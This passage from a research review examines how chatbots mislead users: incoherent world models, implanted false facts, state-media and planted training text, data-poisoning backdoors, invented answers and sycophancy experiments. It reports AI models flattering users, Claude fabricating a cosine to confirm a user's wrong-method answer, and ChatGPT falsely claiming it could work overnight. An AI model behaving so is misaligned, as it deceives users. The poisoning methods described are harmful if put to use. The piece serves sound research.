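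The researchers repeated the agreement tests on harder questions, including conversations in which the user assumes something false without stating it. The behaviours remained partly separate, but the effects were less clear. The models they steered had at most 30 billion parameters. Only a company could check whether its own larger model has the same structure, because steering requires access to the model's internal values.

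### An incoherent street map

A model's learned picture of the world is easier to inspect when that world is small. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan. They generated millions of routes from records of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs, and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained language models from scratch to predict the next direction, without showing them a map.

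One model was trained on the shortest routes through a city. When it was tested on pairs of places that did not appear together in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and almost every turn was legal. Someone using it for ordinary journeys might reasonably have concluded that it had learned an accurate map of the city.

The researchers then tested the model for contradictions. If two taxis have reached the same corner by different streets and are going to the same place, the same onward routes are open to both. The model should treat their positions as identical, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test. A model trained on random wanderings through the city scored 0.50. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by that model's directions and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They also added random mistakes to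 correct directions, at the same rate as the model's own errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes could not explain the impossible streets.

The faulty map mattered when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed probability of replacing the model's direction with another legal one, and the model had to find its way from there. The table shows how often it still produced a valid route.

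| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of journeys would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so the model apparently failed on most journeys that included a detour.

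The random wanderings trained the second model to reach places from unusual positions. It also had about 40 times as much training text and was much larger, so the variety of routes may not be the only reason it did better.

Vafa and colleagues found similar contradictions in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about what could still be true, and it scored 0.21 on the consistency test.

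GPT-4 is old, and current models can reason for longer or consult a real map. The taxi models also learned only from directions, whereas a commercial model is trained on many other kinds of material about Manhattan. The experiment is still a good reason not to infer that a model has a coherent picture of a subject from its correct answers to the usual questions. A slightly unusual question may be enough to reveal that it doesn't. For example, a chatbot could give the right year for the saw's invention and then name an inventor who was born after that year.

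### Implanting a false fact

Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on accurate directions still learned the city's layout poorly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model learns a false claim. They had an AI system write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

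One of the false claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when 350°F is standard. The trained model repeated this claim. The researchers also asked it, without mentioning the claim, for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Its answers tended to fit an oven at 450°F.

The false beliefs also persisted when challenged. Telling the models that part of their recent training was false and that they should rely on common sense reduced belief in the claims only slightly. When another AI model pointed out contradictions in four-turn debates, the trained models often tried to persuade it that the claims were true. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Qwen3-32B, trained in the same way, noted in its reasoning that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

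A false claim in the system prompt had a shallower effect than one in the training text. The model used the claim in its work but often gave it up when challenged, so a user may find the mistake easier to correct.

The training worked best when the claim was plausible. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model used the false law in physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal numbers to tell true statements from false ones. Most classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter method, applied to a smaller Llama model, identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, such as invented events set after the model's original training data ended.

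The error about the toolmaker is also plausible. If it behaves like the claim about cakes, asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" or telling it to think harder would do little good. Better evidence from outside would be more likely to help.

However, few real mistakes have 40,000 documents about them, and the researchers included no documents disputing the claim in the same batch. They also added their documents after the main training, when new material may have more influence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how firmly a model can hold a false belief than of how easily such a belief forms. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked better on larger models, so there is little reason to expect size alone to protect current products.

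### State media in the training text

Governments produce a lot of text that repeats the same claims, and most of it is free to copy. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this text affects what models say. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts, and about 200,000 more from an app that promotes official ideology. Then they searched a large public collection of web text for long passages that matched these articles.

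Matches appeared in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove few of them.

The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary web text. They then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds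 of text had a smaller effect.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, as did the version trained on ordinary web text. The version trained on scripted news said that China is a democratic country. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, and a more favourable answer is not necessarily false. The answers about autocracy show that at least some of the changes were large.

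Training on Chinese text affected answers in Chinese most, followed by answers in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for a similar language effect in their answers. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers and asked people which was more favourable to the Chinese government. People chose the answer to the Chinese question 75% of the time. The Chinese government does not control OpenAI, so training text is a more likely explanation than a censorship rule. Chinese writing might be more favourable to China even without state control, but a comparison of 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly in that country, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free.

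Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the tests of commercial models on current systems. Every model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and newer models could complete more phrases from state media from memory. He did not repeat the training experiment, which used Llama 2. That model had been trained on little Chinese, so a few thousand articles could change it more than they would change a model already trained on billions of words of Chinese. Waight and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say they cannot know how closely their experiment resembles a company's training.

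China may not be a special case. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* has since found state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in the text developers use for training.

### Planted text

State media write for people, and their effect on AI models is probably accidental, but some publishers may be writing for the models. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that the aim was to get them into AI training data. A publisher who does this means to deceive, but a chatbot that repeats the claims is only passing on an error.

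Researchers disagree about how much the network matters. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of the answers. About 8% of the answers cited a Pravda site, often to dispute its claims. Most of these citations appeared in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

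The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was promoting, and some of its prompts imitated a person who wanted help spreading them, so its figure of a third is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. The other team's lower figure depends just as much on its choice of questions. Neither test shows that Pravda articles have changed a model's training, because a chatbot that cites a live web page may have just found it by searching.

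Experiments show that text planted in training data can change how a model behaves. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a small model's training text with false claims about vaccines. Harmful answers became about 5% more common, while the model's scores on standard medical tests stayed the same. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About the same number worked for models of very different sizes, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. If the same is true of planted falsehoods, training on more text would offer little protection.

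That condition may well not hold, because a rare trigger phrase has no competition in the training text, whereas a false claim about a war competes with everything else people have written about the war. Planted text is probably most dangerous on obscure subjects, where the microscope error also survived.

### Familiar names and invented answers

To explain inventions such as the patent number, researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether a model makes up an answer or replies "I don't know". *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined small open models from Google's Gemma family. The researchers gave the models names of athletes, films, cities and songs, and used a method that breaks a model's internal numbers into simpler patterns, called features. Some features became active when the model could recall facts about the person or thing named,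 and others when it couldn't.

Steering showed that these features affect the answers. When the researchers strengthened the feature for an unknown name, the chat model declined to answer questions about athletes who were familiar from its training data. When they strengthened the feature for a known name, it made up facts about people who were not in that data. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any training as a chatbot. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the chatbot to use an existing familiarity signal when declining to answer.

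Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic, found a similar mechanism in a commercial product, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe features that make the model more likely to reply that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name switches them off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it didn't know. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

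The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Its internal activity suggested that the familiar name had switched off the default refusal, even though the model didn't know which papers were his. This would help to explain why Fan and colleagues found more invented content about obscure real papers than about fictitious ones, since a real name may be just familiar enough to stop the model from declining.

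The famous toolmaker's name might have the same effect on a question about patents. But the man's chatbot may work differently, and the evidence from Claude consists of a few examples. The Anthropic researchers say their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied short questions about people, and it is unclear whether a familiar name has as much influence in a long answer that mentions dozens of names.

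Training can make invention more common in models that already know a lot. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) further trained a Google model on factual questions and varied only how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. One explanation is that the training also taught it to state things it did not know. The experiment used short questions and did not let the model abstain, so the effect may be smaller in a chatbot whose developer also trains it to decline questions.

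Invention and sycophancy may share some internal causes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of the units in several open models were enough to predict when the model would invent something. Strengthening those units made the models more compliant, for example more likely to accept false premises in a question. The units already predicted invention in the base models, so post-training did not create them.

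In one case from the Anthropic study, agreeing with the user seems to have led Claude directly to invent a number. The user asked Claude to check his calculation of 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and said his answer was 4. Claude could not compute that cosine. It wrote that the value was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The researchers found that Claude had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

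## Experiments with users

Claude's confirmation of that calculation would mislead the user only if he believed it. To find out when people believe such answers, researchers assign volunteers at random to different chatbots and compare the volunteers' beliefs afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. Most of these experiments are about sycophancy, and fewer are about slanted or invented answers.

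### How often models take the user's side

The best-known study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. Its first author also led the ELEPHANT study. Before testing people, the researchers audited 11 models with 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers forum users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

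According to the paper, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This could mean a relative increase or a gap in percentage points, and press reports don't always make clear which. For example, Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives "48 percent more" for the requests for advice.

The paper's numbers show that the 49% figure is a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, 48 points more. A relative increase of 49% would have taken the models only to 58%, and even the lowest-scoring model endorsed the action 77% of the time. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the forum blamed the writer, so a relative increase can't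 be calculated. According to Stanford (2026), the 49 is an average over these two sets of prompts.

The rates for requests for advice and harmful acts exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done, and most replies did neither. An earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives the full counts. The models differ from people more in how rarely they object than in how often they endorse. When users asked for advice, GPT-4o endorsed their action in 19% of all its replies and people did so in 12%, but GPT-4o objected in only 2% and people in 19%.

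The models' average endorsement rate for the harmful acts was 47%, with individual models ranging from 22% to 71%. There is no human figure to compare these with. All of the models are now old. The experiments matter more than the audit because they show how such replies affect people.

### Who was in the right

In the first two experiments, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose author the forum had blamed. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read either GPT-4o's original reply, which cleared the writer, or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The system prompt instructed one version of the chatbot to treat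 the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
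| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read the critical one. Neither the reply's tone nor whether it was labelled as AI-written made a difference to these judgements, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

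The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives. Willingness to make amends fell by only a third as much as in the first experiment, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Experiments with imaginary situations may therefore exaggerate a chatbot's effect on its users. Even the third experiment measured only intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised.

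The participants' real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous, such as one over not inviting a sibling to a party, so nobody can say that those who felt in the right were mistaken. But the researchers had fixed the chatbot's verdict in advance, regardless of what the participants had done, so any change of mind it caused was unwarranted.

A more serious weakness is that both chatbots took sides. One praised users' behaviour and the other criticised it, so the experiments can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of blame. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

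### Agreement compared with neutrality

Other experiments include a neutral comparison, and in some of them the effect on people's judgement largely disappears. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. Ibrahim also led the experiment on training models for warmth, and Cheng and Lee are among the co-authors. In the longest study, 1,364 Americans were split between a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives, a challenging chatbot, and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

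People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic and neutral groups had the same level of intellectual humility. In a separate study of 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

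The groups differed in how they felt about other people. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

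The study lasted three weeks, which is long for this kind of research. But the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so the study provides little evidence about whether sycophancy builds up when each conversation continues the last. Allan Brooks, by contrast, spent 300 hours with a product that remembered earlier chats.

Results differ for political conversations. In 2025 Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments in which more than 3,000 people talked to chatbots. Some discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that disagreed or one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

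According to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, people who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions and more certainty than the control group, who talked about pets. The disagreeing chatbot had no effect on either. Criticism can't explain this result, since nobody had criticised the control group. Discussing the subject can't easily explain it either, because the people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot had also discussed it.

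The two teams also got different results on vanity. Rathje and colleagues found that the agreeing chatbot led people to rate themselves more highly for intelligence, kindness and other good qualities. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant rise in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. One possible reason is that political arguments have an opposing side, so agreement implies that the user is cleverer than the people on it. Another is that even a neutral discussion of one's own problems is slightly flattering.

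### True examples, chosen to agree

In most of these experiments, nobody can check whether the participants' beliefs are right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, solved this problem by giving people a puzzle with a definite answer. They started from a mathematical argument about a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't realise that the chatbot picks its examples to suit her.

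Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind some sets of three numbers. She gives a 50% chance each to "even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two". Suppose also that 100 sets fit the first rule, and ten of those also fit the second. She tells the chatbot that she thinks the numbers go up by two, and it shows her 8, 10, 12. That set had a one in ten chance of coming up under the second rule and a one in 100 chance under the first, so she multiplies her odds on the second rule by ten. This raises her confidence in it from 50% to 91%, and another such example raises it to 99%.

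Her reasoning would be correct if the examples came from the real rule. But the chatbot produced them from her own guess, so they contain no information about which rule is right. If she had guessed "even numbers", the chatbot would have drawn from all 100 sets. Nine times out of ten, the set would not have gone up by two, and she would have dropped the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove that these movements cancel out across many users. In this example, half the users guess the narrow rule and end at 91%. The other half guess the broad rule, and nine-tenths of them end at 0% while one-tenth happen to see a set going up by two and end at 91%. The average belief in the narrow rule is

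0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5

which is where everyone began. As a group they have learned nothing, although nearly every one of them is now more confident. The simulated spirals of belief described earlier work in a similar way, but there the chatbot responds to an opinion that the user restates in every round.

To test the argument, the researchers recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another three numbers. The researchers varied only GPT-5.1's instructions.

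| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No special instructions, but told to praise | 11.8% | not reported |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The last row matters most because nobody had told that chatbot to agree. Its users found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and became slightly more confident while failing. Every example it gave could have been correct, so a fact-checker would have found nothing to object to. Users of the chatbot told to praise them did no worse than users of the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably held people back more than compliments did.

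The difference in results between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them could be due to chance. About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw agreeable examples, perhaps because being wrong repeatedly is annoying. But even if a fifth of the random group had left without finding the rule, its success rate would still be about 24%, four times that of the ordinary chatbot group.

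The puzzle is very unlike most conversations. Participants earned $1.10, typically spent five minutes on it, and had no reason to care about even numbers. Someone deciding whether to sue an airline would presumably look harder for evidence against his idea. But he might also want much more strongly to be right, which the mathematical argument leaves out, so higher stakes might not protect him.

### People like the chatbot that agrees

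Findings about what people enjoy are more consistent. In all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its advice as objective.

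Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging one wrote longer answers and worked through their thoughts in more depth. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one.

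Lee's headline summary is that the challenging chatbot taught people more, but his fuller account is only that they felt they had learned more. A difficult conversation can feel educational without being so. Lee gives no effect sizes, but his result for the default model still matters because it agrees with Batista and Griffiths, who found the same on a task with a right answer. A Michigan study of chatbots that disagree, also discussed under remedies, examines whether challenge can be made useful.

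These preferences matter more if people don't discount the flattery they enjoy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. The *Science* article calls such descriptions frequent, but in the earlier version Cheng and colleagues counted them in 7% of the comments about the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those about the critical one. These figures are low partly because participants weren't asked about objectivity, but they show that participants were about as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot impartial as the critical one.

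### Slanted chatbots and writing assistants

A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user further in the direction they already favour, while a politically slanted one pushes everyone the same way and so could change what a whole population thinks.

In an early experiment from 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to suggest continuations that favoured one side. People with the assistant argued for its side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own stated opinions had also moved towards that side. The survey result suggests that they had not only been accepting the assistant's sentences to save effort.

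Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of conversation instead. They gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. In one task, participants formed opinions on obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law of 1900. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between services such as education and policing. In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's side, even when its slant opposed their own party's. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, though the link was weak.

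Obscure subjects are a sensible choice for an experiment because people who have never heard of a law have no opinion to defend. For the same reason, the result may not apply to abortion or immigration, though it may apply quite well to ordinary use, since people often ask chatbots about subjects they know nothing about.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with the help of slanted suggestions from an AI assistant. Their views, too, moved towards the assistant's. Most participants were unaware of the slant and of its influence on them. Warning people beforehand that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them afterwards. The warned user in the simulated spirals fared much better, but that user reasoned perfectly, which is a lot to expect of people while they are writing.

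The same suggestions had a weaker effect on people who read them as ordinary text than on people who wrote with them. Perhaps people who accept a suggestion while typing come to see it as their own idea. If so, a label on the product will not help much, because people will have already expressed the opinion by the time they think about it.

In all of these experiments, the researchers installed the slant on purpose and probably made it stronger than any in a mainstream chatbot. The experiments show that a slant can change opinions, but we can still only guess how much opinions are changed by the milder leanings that auditors have found in commercial models.

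### What users recognise as manipulation

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that classified misleading output, applied the idea of "dark patterns" to conversation. In web design, the term means tricks such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. They included patterns that no developer had intended. To learn what people overlook, they showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and interviewed them about the differences.

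Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed an authority it didn't have, pushed a product or asked for private information. They also noticed when it agreed with them without any basis. But they often accepted flattery, politeness and long-windedness as the way chatbots talk, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A smaller group recognised the manipulation and liked it anyway, because they found it comforting or entertaining.

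The study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and 34 people are too few for percentages to be meaningful. But its design probably made the manipulation easier to spot, because participants saw the two replies side by side, while a real user sees only one. The man with the pruning saw has no plainer answer to compare with the congratulations he received, so he has even less reason to notice that they are excessive.

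### Confidence in wrong answers

The main question about invented content is whether readers can tell it from knowledge. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did.

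These are separate problems. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about the history of tools, all in an equally assured tone. Internally, it gives five of its answers a 90% chance of being right and the other five 30%, and those chances are accurate, so about six of the ten are right. A reader who gives each answer an 80% chance expects eight right answers, which is two too many. She also can't tell which five to look up, although the model's internal probabilities identify them.

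Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both problems shrank when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers sounded doubtful. This is good evidence that chatbots mislead people partly through their uniform tone, and that an invented detail such as a patent number is more convincing after three paragraphs of explanation than on its own.

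Participants could not look anything up, and some of the questions were too specialised for them to judge. The experiment is therefore a fair model of someone asking about an unfamiliar subject, but not of a doctor asking about her own field. Participants who rated an answer as probably right also may not have believed it a week later.

In a 2024 study of eyewitness memory, Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then questioned some of them through a chatbot. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail, such as a car when the robbers had come on foot. If a participant accepted the detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated. The people questioned by the chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions on a form. A week later they still had as many false memories.

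This experiment is the clearest demonstration that a conversation can leave someone with a lasting false belief about a simple fact. But the researchers wrote the false details themselves, and the chatbot only agreed with them and elaborated. The comparison with the form suggests how much that agreement and elaboration adds. The experiment is better evidence about sycophancy than about a model that invents details, such as a robber's car, on its own.

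A 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues tested whether programmers noticed errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. Participants compared ChatGPT's answers to real programming questions with answers that people had written on a popular forum. They overlooked the wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and sometimes preferred those answers because they were thorough and well written. The study had only 12 participants and no random assignment, and the model is now several generations old. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, while most readers have no such easy way to check a patent number.

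### The source with the least evidence

The evidence that people come to believe an AI's errors is most limited for errors from its learned world model. None of these experiments showed people a mistake that a model had learned from human writing and later compared their beliefs with those of people who had not seen it. Some of the wrong answers in the studies by Steyvers and Kabir were probably mistakes of this kind, but the researchers did not sort the errors by source.

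Such an experiment would be harder to run than it sounds. To test the error about the toolmaker, a researcher could ask a group of people to name the inventor of the pruning saw, show half of them the chatbot's answer, and ask everyone again a week later. This test would not work on keen gardeners, because they have read the books the model was trained on and already believe that the toolmaker invented the saw. The chatbot can only confirm their false belief or fail to correct it, and to measure that harm the researcher would have to compare the chatbot with one that names the true inventor.

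## Measurements of real use

To find out how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life, researchers need records of real use, such as saved conversations, court decisions and surveys of what people do. Experiments can't show this because the researchers choose both the errors and the people who see them.

### Conversations with Claude

The largest study of saved conversations comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations with "reality distortion potential", meaning those that might leave a person with false beliefs, and for conversations in which people handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

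To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations in which the user had malicious aims and irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. The rates for reality distortion come from a summary by Anthropic.

| Rating | What Claude did | How often |
|---|---|---|
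| Mild | Was sycophantic, or left a minor factual error uncorrected | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Supported questionable beliefs, left misperceptions unchallenged or gave biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirmed delusions or gave fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. The researchers also looked for signs that the user had accepted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or ending a relationship because of the belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, and most of these users expressed no regret. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers examined each conversation separately, and someone who acts on a false belief a week later may never mention it to Claude.

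The true rate could also be lower than 0.048%, because false alarms could inflate a rate this low. If the rater wrongly saw signs of a false belief in one innocent conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about two-fifths of the 0.048%. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale that includes "none". A rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

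Among the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common problem was sycophantic agreement. False precision, meaning specific claims about things Claude could not know, was second, and outright fabrication was rare. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Claude distorts people's view of reality more by agreeing too readily or sounding too certain than by inventing things. That may be right for personal conversations, but their method would miss a lot of invention. They had already excluded purely technical conversations, where a model might invent a software package. A rater that sees only the conversation would also struggle to tell a made-up date or book title from a real one.

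Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, which a new model alone would not explain, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

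Part of the rise may reflect which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose five in every 100 rated conversations could mislead someone and 40 are complaints about obvious failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model halves the failures, and so the complaints about them, 80 rated conversations remain. The share that could mislead someone rises from 5% to 6.25%, although there are still five of them.

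Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others, even when the users seemed to have adopted a false belief. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that thumbs-up clicks helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Anthropic's own reward model did not clearly favor harmful replies. When the researchers used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful ones, the share of harmful replies changed little. Users' clicks may therefore be a riskier training signal than a reward model that a developer has also trained for honesty.

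### People who reported delusions

A random sample contains few conversations like Allan Brooks's, so for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) sought out 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and collected 391,562 messages from them. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Brooks helped the team find participants. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and some had appeared in news stories.

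The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how common delusional conversations are. The support group's records can't show this either, because they include only people who came to its attention. Chandra and colleagues report that the group had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026.

Moore and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the messages for 28 features, such as flattery or talk of the chatbot being conscious. They checked 560 messages by hand and agreed with the model on 77.9% of them. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.57, where 0 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.61.

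The model's agreement with people was just 0.08 when labeling false claims by the chatbot about its own abilities, so the study is a poor measure of how often chatbots make such claims. These claims played a large part in Brooks's case. For example, ChatGPT told him that it could keep working while he slept.

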